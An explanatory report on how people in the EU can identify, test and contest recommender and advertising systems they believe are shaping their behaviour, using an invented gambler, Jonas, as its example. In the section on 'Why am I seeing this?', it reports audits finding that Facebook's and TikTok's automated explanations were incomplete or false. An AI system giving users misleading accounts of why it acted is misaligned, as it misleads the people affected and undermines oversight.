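# Recourse for people who believe automated systems are shaping their behavior

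## What recourse against automated influence involves

A recommender system is software that selects or orders what a user sees, such as the next video in a feed or the products at the top of a shopping page. Advertising systems and chatbots also tailor their output to each user. Some people believe that one of these systems is changing their behavior, for example by leading them to bet more or sleep less. Recourse is a way for such a person to identify the system, contest what it does and get a response.

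Identifying the system means finding out which software acted, which company runs it and what data it used. Contesting it means sending an objection to someone with the power to make changes. A response is either a change or a refusal with reasons the person can check, so an automatic acknowledgement does not count. The order of the steps matters because an objection to a social network achieves little if the pressure came from a bookmaker's emails.

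Computer scientists use "recourse" more narrowly. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), recourse is meant to change a future decision, and contestability a past one. A rejected loan applicant who learns what to improve before reapplying has recourse in this sense, while one who gets the rejection revoked has contested it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) presents the two as counterparts that are both meant to help people reach the outcome they want. Someone who suspects that a feed is shaping their behavior usually wants something of each, both an account of what has already happened and a change in what the feed shows them next.

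Jonas, an invented user, lives in an EU country and watches short videos most evenings on one of the largest platforms. Over several months he has noticed more clips of people celebrating winning bets, with more bookmakers' adverts between them. He has also been betting more over the same period. He thinks the clips and adverts are the reason, and he wants to know whether that is true and how to make it stop.

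### How a recommender system works

EU law defines "recommender system" broadly. The term covers any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information to users or to set the order or prominence of that information, including in search results (Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan, *Action Recommended*, Verfassungsblog, 2023).

Most such systems work in four stages, described in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then uses a quick, shallow calculation to pick promising candidates from the remaining items, which can number in the billions. Next, it ranks the candidates by scoring each one for the particular user and context. Finally, it adjusts the order for other purposes, such as avoiding ten similar videos in a row. Platforms narrow the selection in stages because none has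 the computing power to rank everything for everyone in real time. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a typical large system as starting with thousands of candidates and narrowing them down.

The ranking score does most of the work. On most platforms, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), it is mainly a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will interact with the item in various ways, for instance by clicking, commenting or sharing. The industry's word for these interactions is engagement. In a simplified form:

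score = w₁ × P(watches to the end) + w₂ × P(likes) + w₃ × P(shares)

The platform chooses the weights (w), and a statistical model estimates the probabilities (P) from the behavior of this user and others. Suppose the weights are 1 for watching to the end, 5 for liking and 10 for sharing. The model estimates that Jonas will finish a cooking clip with a probability of 0.40, like it with 0.06 and share it with 0.015, which gives a score of 0.85. A betting clip with estimates of 0.50, 0.04 and 0.01 scores 0.80, so the cooking clip comes first. Jonas then watches a few betting clips to the end without liking or sharing any, but the estimate that he will finish the next one rises to 0.70. That clip now scores 1.00 and moves ahead of the cooking clip, although nobody at the platform chose to show Jonas more betting and he did not ask for it.

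This feedback loop is at the centre of the EU's current case against TikTok. In a press release of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission described a feed that recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it. The loop also makes Jonas's reactions harder to interpret. He can only react to what the feed shows him, so the record of his reactions partly reflects the platform's earlier selections. Inferring his tastes from that record, as the model does, overstates how much of the pattern began with him.

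Accounts differ on the purpose of this process. The Future of Free Speech's *How Recommendation Systems Work* (2025) describes the goal as predicting what will most likely interest each user, while the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes it as finding the items that best serve the platform's goals. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026), Katarzyna Szymielewicz of Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, writes more bluntly of systems optimised for short-term profit. A weighted sum can fit any of these descriptions, depending on which interactions the platform counts and how heavily. However, the sum in the example above has no term for whether Jonas is glad the next morning that he watched, so a platform would have to add one to take that into account.

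The predictions about Jonas are a form of profiling, which in EU law means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as interests or behavior. Targeted advertising generally needs a profile, while a chronological feed does not. The advertising runs on a separate system from the feed. The advertiser describes an audience or uploads a customer list, and the platform predicts who in it will respond. Notifications bring the user back to the app, and a platform can use the same data to time them. Other features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, need no profile. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists both among the features the Commission objected to, along with push notifications and the personalised recommender.

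Jonas may be dealing with the platform's ranking, its advertising system, an endless feed that would hold his attention whatever it showed, and a bookmaker that has his email address and betting history. These influences are hard for him to tell apart.

### The two main EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over the use of their personal data. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data are used, must honour those rights. According to the European Commission's *Who does the data protection law apply to?*, the law covers organisations that process personal data as part of the activities of an EU branch, wherever the processing happens, and organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it or monitor their behavior there. Both the video platform and the bookmaker can therefore be controllers for Jonas. Independent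 data protection authorities in each member state enforce the law, and individuals can also sue. The text may soon change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. That position would keep the existing definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but the member states still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

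The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online services such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. It has applied since August 2023 to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and since February 2024 to other platforms, with an exemption for micro and small enterprises. According to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025), national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise compliance in their own countries and take complaints from the public, while the Commission alone enforces the strictest rules for the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of global annual turnover. Those rules require the platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks to society or to users' rights and wellbeing. Gahntz and Pershan point out that the assessment must consider the design of the recommender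 system. A bookmaker that sells only its own bets generally falls outside the DSA, so Jonas has to rely on data protection and gambling law for recourse against the bookmaker's emails.

### Decisions and influence

Most procedures for challenging an automated system assume that it made a discrete decision about a particular person at a particular time, such as refusing them credit or suspending their account. The affected person knows that something happened and roughly when, but may still struggle to challenge it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who learns that the reasons for refusal were a thin credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio, but who cannot test whether the refusal was correct. The paper proposes a right to resubmit the case with altered inputs and see whether the outcome changes. This right would likewise cover discrete acts with material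 adverse effects, including refusals of jobs, credit or housing, content removals and account terminations.

Automated influence is the accumulated effect of many small selections, none of which need be wrong or even noticeable. In the European Commission's case against TikTok, investigators concentrated on videos that were neither illegal nor against the platform's own rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day", as Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. Officials argued that such videos could look harmless individually but do damage through repetition. These findings are preliminary, and TikTok may contest them before any final decision. However, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok accepts in its own risk report for 2025 that repeated viewing may harm wellbeing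 even when the material complies with the rules.

A complaint of this kind is hard to even start under a procedure designed to review decisions. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists what users may contest, which includes restrictions on their accounts, sanctions against their content, and a platform's rejection of their reports of illegal content. Jonas has posted nothing, his account has not been restricted, and the clips he objects to may be legal. He receives no notice that he could appeal, and there is no date from which a time limit could run.

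The DSA's procedures protect people who post content far more than people who view it, as the rules on demotion show. Demotion means lowering a post's visibility without removing it. Gahntz and Pershan note that the DSA counts this as content moderation, so the platform must generally notify the person whose post was demoted. A viewer has no equivalent right to a notice when the same ranking system makes betting clips more visible to them.

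If a reviewer did take up the complaint, checking items one by one would turn up nothing. TikTok has the same difficulty measuring its own safeguards. Its main tool against repetition, which it calls dispersion, spaces out similar videos that its rules permit. Isola found that TikTok supports its estimate of the remaining risk with counts of the rule-breaking videos it removed. Those counts don't show whether a user is still getting repeated permitted videos on the same theme.

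Remedies also have to be different. Reversing a suspension restores the account, but reversing one selection changes only a few seconds of viewing. A lasting change in how the platform selects content for him would help Jonas, but the app's existing controls may not deliver it. The Commission's investigators concluded that refreshing the feed on TikTok helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

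A feed influences a user through what he chooses to watch, so the platform can always reply that he chose to watch it. A bank's refusal of a loan, by contrast, takes effect whatever the applicant does next. The platform can also say that the clips appeared because he had liked similar ones, an explanation that Gahntz and Pershan dismiss as offering no meaningful insight into how the system works.

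The line between decision and influence is somewhat blurred, because platforms make decisions about influence when they set the weights, fix how much repetition to tolerate or choose which users get a safeguard. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, concerning Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His account was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Placing accounts in that group was an important decision, but it covered about a tenth of users at once, and a user could hardly have detected it from the feed. There is also some room for argument over when targeting a person crosses the GDPR's legal threshold for a decision.

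Complaints about influence tend to become complaints about something more specific. In a real English case close to Jonas's situation, a former problem gambler sued Sky Betting & Gaming, arguing that its extensive profiling and direct marketing had fuelled his gambling. He won in the High Court in January 2025 because the company had not obtained his valid consent to cookies and marketing emails, according to Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim* (2025). The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling the following year. According to SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* (2026), it reasoned that the test of consent is objective and depends on what the person did or communicated, not on their state of mind or personal vulnerability. Both courts were deciding whether he had consented, a much narrower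 question than whether the marketing had influenced him.

The DSA's systemic-risk duties address influence directly, at the level of the whole platform. Enforcing them takes considerable effort. Commission officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years developing their investigative tools. They obtained internal TikTok documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. If the findings stand, TikTok may have to change its feed for everyone. Jonas would benefit, but he would still not know how the feed had affected him.

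### When the belief may be mistaken

He may also be wrong about the cause. Suspicion of these systems is widespread enough that researchers study it. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) analysed what citizens, civil society groups and businesses in Europe wrote about recommender systems in a public consultation on the DSA. These responses are good evidence of what worries people, but they come from those who cared enough to write in, and they cannot show how often a particular suspicion is correct.

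If Jonas is right, the feed or the adverts made him bet more than he otherwise would have, and he needs a change in what he is shown and perhaps some redress for his losses. He could just as easily be partly right. His betting might have picked up when the football season began, with the feed then prolonging an interest that would have faded by November. Or the adverts might have increased his betting while the clips made no difference. A useful answer would separate these causes, at least roughly, so that he knows which company to approach about each.

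It is also possible that nothing unusual happened. A big tournament can fill feeds across the country with betting clips, including his. Or the number of clips may not have risen, and he may notice them more now that he is losing money. A person can test some of these possibilities alone, within limits, but the companies hold much of the evidence.

Recourse therefore has to include a convincing way to show people when they are mistaken. Even an accurate denial is not enough on its own, since a platform with something to hide would send the same message. Jonas would need something he could check, such as a monthly count of the betting clips and adverts on his account, next to the average for other users in his country.

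## What users are told about the systems that act on them

People who believe an automated system is shaping their behavior can start with what companies already publish. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain how they rank content and to label adverts. Very large online platforms must also keep a public archive of the adverts they have shown. Some platforms tell users why they were shown a particular post, and X has released parts of its ranking code.

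### The ranking statement

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. According to the text in Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, the explanation must tell users why the platform suggests certain information to them, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Every user gets the same text and can see it without submitting anything.

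The article is open to interpretation on how much detail is enough. According to *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, platforms need not list every parameter or disclose how they weight each one. This reading is plausible because a company can explain why one factor matters more than another without giving a number.

If Jonas's app is TikTok, he will find the statement in the help centre, because TikTok's terms only link to it. Reviglio and Fabbri, in *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, found the same arrangement at Instagram in 2024 and thought it might breach Article 27. The version of TikTok's page online in 2025 sorted the factors into three groups: the user's interactions, such as liking a video, watching it in full or skipping it; the content, including sounds, hashtags and view counts; and details such as language, location and device type. According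 to the page, interactions, which could include time spent watching, generally counted for more than the other factors for most users.

Jonas learns from the page that watching a betting clip to the end can bring him more of them even if he never presses "like", but not how much more this counts than, say, his location. The page also contains nothing about why the system showed him a particular clip on a particular evening, or about his own profile, such as whether the system has marked him as a keen gambler. To find out, he would have to make a personal data request.

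Independent auditors check each year whether the largest platforms comply with the DSA, including Article 27. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of their reports, found that the auditors' methods varied. YouTube's auditors changed the recommendation settings and checked whether the results changed. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms differ in their users and in how they are used. The review also criticised the auditors for overlooking how people experience the controls. A favourable audit is therefore weak evidence that a platform's statement gives users an accurate picture.

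### Published ranking code

Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. The documentation for its main ranking model listed the weights in use that April: 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and minus 369 for a report. If the model predicted that a user was equally likely to like a post and to reply to it, the predicted reply added 27 times as much to the post's score as the predicted like. TikTok's help page gives less precise information.

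The release left out the advertising code and the trained model that estimated the probabilities, so users could not recalculate their own feeds. In January 2026 X released code for a newer system, this time without the values of the weights. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

Even if Jonas knew the weights, he could not explain a betting clip's score without the platform's estimates of what he would do. No public release can contain those estimates, because they are specific to him.

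### Labels on adverts

The rules for adverts are more specific. Under Article 26 of the DSA, a platform must make clear to users, in real time, that an item is an advert, on whose behalf it appears and, if different, who paid for it. Users must also be able to go directly from the advert to "meaningful information" about the main targeting parameters and any way to change them. Jonas could learn, for example, that a bookmaker was targeting men in his country who are interested in football.

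The clips of people celebrating their winnings are harder to classify. A bookmaker may have paid some of those people, but the DSA's definition of an advert covers only promotion that the platform itself is paid to present. When a bookmaker pays the person in the clip directly, the platform's main duty is to provide a way to declare the payment. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, found that TikTok officially complies by offering this function and has no further obligation.

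The audit also measured how closely commercial content followed users' interests. For minors, the targeting effect in influencer and brand promotion, whether labelled or not, was about 84 to 93 percentage points. For adults, the effect in formal adverts was 10 to 16 points. Because these groups differ in both age and type of advert, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either. However, the result for minors shows that promotion outside the legal definition can follow a person's interests very closely. The researchers' classifier was around 90% accurate using only publicly visible features, which suggests that TikTok could label much of this material without waiting for creators to declare it.

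### "Why am I seeing this?"

Many platforms put an explanation behind a button on the advert or post. Researchers tested these explanations on Facebook first. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) collected 26,000 adverts and their explanations from 35 users over five months. The researchers could not use these to check whether the explanations were true, because they did not know whom the advertisers had targeted. So they bought adverts themselves and, in 96 successful experiments, compared their chosen targeting with the explanation the recipient saw.

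Facebook's explanations were incomplete. When the researchers targeted people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, the explanation mentioned only one of the two. Facebook favored demographic details over interests, and common attributes over rarer ones. An advertiser could exploit this by adding a common attribute to hide a sensitive one. For instance, if a bookmaker targeted people interested in both football and payday loans, the explanation might mention only football. Some explanations were also misleading, giving location as a possible reason even when the researchers had not specified one.

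Facebook replied, Quartz reported, that people find very detailed explanations creepy, although the same people also wanted explanations to be specific. It added that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews adverts before publication. This review may stop a harmful advert, but it does not make the explanations of approved adverts more complete. Facebook has since revised the tool, so the findings apply to an older version.

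TikTok's explanations for its video recommendations did worse in a later test. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts, recorded everything the accounts did, and compared those actions with TikTok's explanations. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, although that account had never posted a comment. Other reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, were so general that they appeared in every explanation.

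A false reason could do Jonas more harm than a vague one. If the app says it shows him the clips because he commented on similar videos, he may try to stop them by commenting less, when they actually come back because he watches them to the end. He also has no record of his own behavior as complete as the researchers had, so he may not realise the explanation is wrong.

TikTok's general claims about the feed can leave out just as much. Its announcement of the explanation tool, quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, said that the ranking adjusts for things users indicate they are not interested in. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, found that marking videos "Not Interested" reduced unwanted content, but that the option was hard to find in the interface. Once the test accounts stopped using it, the same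 topic again came to dominate many of their feeds. The announcement was accurate as far as it went, but it omitted that the effect can wear off.

### Public advert archives

Article 39 of the DSA requires very large online platforms to keep a searchable public archive of adverts. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) against X lists what the platform must record for each advert: its content, on whose behalf it ran, who paid for it, when it ran, which groups the advertiser targeted or excluded, and how many people it reached. The record must stay available until a year after the advert last appeared and must not contain personal data about the people who saw it.

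Jonas therefore cannot look up why he received an advert, but he can use the archive to check whether bookmakers advertised more to everyone. If twice as many betting adverts ran in his country in September as in July, the increase he noticed may have had little to do with him.

He could not have done this on X. A user had to select one member state, one advertiser's account and a period. Users could not search for "betting" or for adverts aimed at people with a particular interest, so they had to know already which bookmaker to look for. Each report took at least three minutes and twenty seconds to arrive, even if it was empty. The Commission's technical staff traced the delay to the design of the tool, which waited for the user's browser to check on the report 100 times at two-second intervals. When they sped up the checks, the same report arrived within seconds.

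Many adverts were also missing. A French research institute randomly sampled 250 adverts that 151 users in France had seen, and found only 58% of them in the archive. Most of the missing adverts came from suspended or deleted accounts, and are probably among those that regulators most want to examine. In a separate check on one large advertiser in Germany, the Commission retrieved more than 260 adverts in May 2024. Five weeks later the report for the same period was empty, although some of those adverts were still less than a year old.

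X argued that the Commission had never issued guidance on how to build an archive, and that not every item has to be searchable because Article 39 deals with the search function and the required information in separate paragraphs. Both points have some basis in the text. X's claim that technical constraints caused the delay is less convincing, because the company had told the Commission that the wait did not depend on the number of adverts. X also noted that its independent auditors had found the archive compliant, but the Commission disagreed with them, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the yearly audits.

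In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for this breach and two others, concerning its blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the US government applied in September 2026 to support the challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). X has nevertheless promised better search features, faster responses and more information about each advert, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan although the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found it insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, after which an outside auditor will assess the changes. X has been required to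 keep an archive since August 2023.

TikTok settled a similar case without a fine. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, TikTok made binding promises to include in its archive the full content of each advert as users see it, with the links, and to update the archive more quickly. Better archives may still reveal little about harm. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concluded that the DSA had so far not made it clearer how well large platforms' safeguards prevent their advertising systems from harming users.

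### A notice next to the price

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has been in force since November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set an individual price must generally display this sentence near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued, arguing that the required wording violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

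People see this pricing notice while they can still walk away, as with a notice that they are talking to an AI. It does not reveal which data the business used or whether other customers pay less. EU consumer law has required a comparable notice for online sales since 2022.

The model would need changing before it could work for a personalised feed, because nearly every item would carry the same sentence and Jonas would soon stop reading it. A message telling him that a third of the videos he watched this week were about betting would give him something to act on.

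### Why platforms disclose so little

Companies have some good reasons to keep their ranking details private. One is that people who know the rules can exploit them, a risk Reviglio and Fabbri acknowledge. If a promoter of betting clips knew that replies counted 27 times as much as likes, he would ask viewers to reply. This is an argument against publishing exact weights to everyone, but telling Jonas that the system considers him interested in betting would hardly help the promoter.

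According to Reviglio and Fabbri, users of Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, can already see the interests that the app has inferred about them, grouped under headings such as food and travel. Users can also deselect an interest or choose how strongly it should count. China's rules on recommendation algorithms provide for these interest tags, and a large commercial platform can evidently operate with them.

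Trade secrets are the other common justification for telling users little. Freshfields notes that even data requests from regulators and approved researchers have to be balanced against intellectual property and the security of the service. A trained ranking model is valuable, and a competitor could learn from it. But protecting trade secrets does not require TikTok to give a false reason for a recommendation, and it does not justify X's slow search tool.

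Claims of confidentiality have also restricted what the public can learn from regulators. The Commission did not at first publish its decision against X, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, observed that outsiders could have reproduced most of the evidence, and doubted that business secrets were the real reason for withholding it. The Commission has since published the decision (MLex, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*). In May 2026 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's refusal to disclose a report on X's compliance with the DSA (Agence Europe, *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*).

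Complexity is a more serious obstacle. Freshfields points out that recommender systems can use millions of factors and change continuously, and that even their technical documentation is hard to understand on its own. Jonas could do little with a full description of such a system, but he could use a short breakdown of one clip's score. In the earlier example, 0.70 of the betting clip's 1.00 points came from the estimate that he would watch to the end, and a platform that ranks clips this way has to calculate that figure anyway.

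## How a person can test whether a system is influencing them

Even a complete explanation of every clip in Jonas's feed would not tell him whether the clips made him bet more. To find that out, he would have to compare what he did with what he would have done otherwise:

effect on Jonas = Y(with the system) − Y(without it)

Y is whichever outcome he cares about, such as the amount he staked in October. Suppose he staked €240 while using the personalised feed. The feed's effect was €90 if he would have staked €150 without it, and zero if he would have staked €240 anyway. His bank statement looks the same in both cases. Because he used the feed that October, nobody, including the platform, can observe what he would have staked without it.

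Suppose a man has a record of 300 betting clips that a system showed him in October. The record would prove what he was shown, but not whether the clips changed how much he bet. Most of the evidence available to him and to outside researchers has the same limit. To measure the effect, someone has to estimate how much he would have bet without the clips, based on either other people's betting or his own at other times.

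### A self-experiment

A person can use a personalized feed on some days and a non-personalized one on others, then compare their own behavior. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed whose selection and order do not depend on a profile of the user. Medical researchers call a trial with a single participant, like this one, an N-of-1 trial.

Jonas should decide at random which days profiling is on, for example by drawing one of 28 slips each morning, 14 marked "on" and 14 marked "off". If he chose the days himself, he might leave profiling on for Saturdays, when there is football and he bets more anyway. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* warns that a trend or regular cycle unrelated to the treatment can lead to wrong conclusions. He should also decide beforehand what he will measure and when he will stop, or he may be tempted to stop on the day the results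 match what he expects.

Suppose he measures his daily minutes in the app. He averages 95 minutes with profiling on and 80 with it off, and in both conditions the standard deviation, a measure of how much the days vary, is 30 minutes. The difference is 15 minutes. Its standard error is:

30 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 11.3 minutes

With 28 days of data, the 95% interval extends about 2.06 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −8 to 38 minutes. Profiling may be costing Jonas more than half an hour a day, or it may be slightly reducing his use. The experiment has settled nothing. It has not cleared the feed either, because a trial this short would detect a true effect of 15 minutes only about one time in four. For an 80% chance of detecting it, he would need:

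2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/15)² ≈ 63 days in each condition

That is 126 days in total, or just over four months. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as long. Betting would be harder to test than viewing time, since most days may have no bets and a few may have very large ones.

The calculation also treats each day as independent, but a losing streak can affect a whole week. According to *N-of-1 Trials in Healthcare*, Wang and Schork (2019) found in *Power and Design Issues in Crossover-Based N-Of-1 Clinical Trials* that the more neighbouring measurements resembled each other, the less likely a trial was to detect a real effect, and that switching between conditions more often partly offset this. Their designs alternated in a fixed order, so the reduction in detection may differ for Jonas's random slips.

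Frequent switching also worsens carry-over from one day to the next. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, states in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a platform should not keep collecting and processing data to profile a user while the non-profiled option is active. If the platform follows this, the "off" days add nothing to Jonas's profile, but the old profile may still be there when he switches back.

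Jonas himself can also carry effects from one day to the next, for example by betting on Saturday on a tip from Friday's clips. Say the personalised feed adds 10 minutes to his use on the same day and 5 on the following day. Leaving it on permanently would add 15 minutes a day, but a comparison of random days would find only about 10, because the carried-over minutes fall on "on" and "off" days alike. He could instead switch every two weeks and ignore the first few days after each switch, but he would have fewer days to compare. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* found in simulations that carry-over also made N-of-1 trials more likely to report effects that did not exist.

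A patient in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it, but Jonas will recognize the non-profiled feed within a minute. *Exploring human biology with N-of-1 clinical trials* lists placebo effects among the complications of such trials, and Jonas may similarly put the phone down sooner on "off" days if he already blames profiling. Taking the figures from the phone's screen-time log and the bookmaker's statements would stop his expectations from distorting the measurements, but those expectations could still change his behavior.

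Even a clear result would apply only to profiling, since autoplay and the bookmaker's emails continue in both conditions. Jonas does not need proof to leave profiling off, because his best estimate of its effect is fifteen minutes a day and he gives up little by going without it. He would need much stronger evidence to claim his losses back in court.

### Test accounts

Researchers can copy an account, though not the person using it. Kaplan and colleagues did this in their TikTok audit. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about one account's viewing, altered them to appear to come from new accounts, and resent them. TikTok then personalised the new accounts' feeds as if those accounts had watched the same videos. In a check with four copies, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the copies' feeds from the original's. They could then make one copy skip videos and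 another press "Not Interested", and compare what each received next.

One of the three topics tested was sports betting. An account searched for betting videos, watched 25 of them, and then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching every betting clip in full and skipping everything else. Of those 200 videos, 89 were about betting, compared with three for an account that skipped everything. Jonas's impression that his feed filled up with betting is therefore quite plausible, although, unlike the test account, he may never have searched for it.

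The researchers first tested the controls on cooking videos. These made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". In the main experiment, with five runs per topic, some copies showed disinterest for a period and then went back to watching. After skipping, betting content rebounded in two of the five runs and cooking content in all five. After "Not Interested", betting content rebounded in one run and cooking content in two. Betting content may be easier to get rid of, but five runs are too few to be sure.

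A larger audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), also found differences between topics. It ran 68 accounts through US connections and recorded more than 80,000 different videos, with a language model deciding which ones each account would watch, like and bookmark. TikTok personalised much more strongly for cooking than for vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, but US politics was an exception among the divisive topics. Test results for one topic are therefore a poor guide to another.

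A large number of videos can make an audit look more reliable than it is. *The DSA's Blind Spot* analysed 7,095 videos, but they came from three pairs of accounts over ten days, and videos from the same account are not independent evidence. Audit results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time.

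A test account has no money to bet, so these audits can measure only what the platform shows in response to a pattern of viewing. They also simplify how people use the platform. The accounts in the cloning study never liked a video or followed anyone, and Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would see the same results.

Jonas can try a crude version of the method by opening a new account on a spare phone, skipping through 200 videos and counting the betting clips. If there are nearly as many as in his own feed, a big tournament is a better explanation than his profile. He should use a new account for each test to prevent carry-over, as the YouTube audit *Empire Amplifier* (2026) did.

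### Donated data and browser extensions

Researchers can also study what real people saw by asking them to donate their data. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 TikTok users who had completed a survey to request their data under the GDPR and share it. TikTok's viewing history covered only the last 180 days and gave just a link and a start time for each video, so the researchers had to look up the content themselves. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), another donation study, could do this for about 70% of the videos in each person's history. Others had been deleted or were no longer public. These gaps may matter for research on betting, because clips that break gambling rules are especially likely to disappear.

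Donated data can include private interactions and what people consume, which public posts do not capture. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) points out that questions about wellbeing or exposure often depend on this information.

Jonas can analyse the same file without a researcher. He could count the betting clips in each week and compare the counts with the dates of his deposits with the bookmaker. If the clips multiplied only after he had started betting more, they cannot have caused the initial rise, though they may have prolonged it. If they multiplied first, his theory could be right, but the start of the football season could also have caused both increases. He should not wait long, since a file requested on 1 December would go back only to early June.

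A browser extension can record or change a feed as it appears. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used one to re-rank volunteers' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, and randomly assigned each person a version. Unlike test accounts, such an experiment can measure effects on people. But only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension kept it for at least a week, and it worked only in a desktop browser.

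The result is also an average for a group. If a feed adds five minutes a day on average, it may add five minutes for everyone, or 50 minutes for one person in ten and nothing for the rest. Jonas could not tell from the average how much time the feed adds to his own day.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Platforms routinely run experiments like this when they test a new feature on some of their users. The results may be the best evidence available on how their feeds affect people. Researchers have asked for access to data from these tests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk.

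Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines, which since August 2026 include ChatGPT. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), researchers can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For other data, a national Digital Services Coordinator must vet them and send the company a request on their behalf. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, handles requests for most of the platforms.

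Jonas cannot use the second route himself. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests in the work, study a systemic risk and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also apply separately for each platform.

The vetted route opened at the end of October 2025 and has been slow. The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), and had approved none as of mid-September, according to Bruns's notes. One team applied on the first day and learned on 19 February that it had failed five of the seven criteria, although two of its members had taken part in a pilot on this kind of access, according to its account in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

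Public data are easier to request but can be incomplete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts had seen on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research tools returned months later, when deletions and moderation could have removed some of it. Platforms have also reduced the access they offer voluntarily. Boutopoulou notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) that X withdrew its free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

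### What users believe about algorithms

With so little evidence to go on, users form their own beliefs about how an algorithm works, partly from what other users tell them. Researchers call these beliefs folk theories. A common one is that TikTok's "Not Interested" button does not work. Kaplan and colleagues did not conclude that the complaints were wrong, despite the reductions they measured. A reduction can be statistically significant and still disappoint someone who expected the videos to stop.

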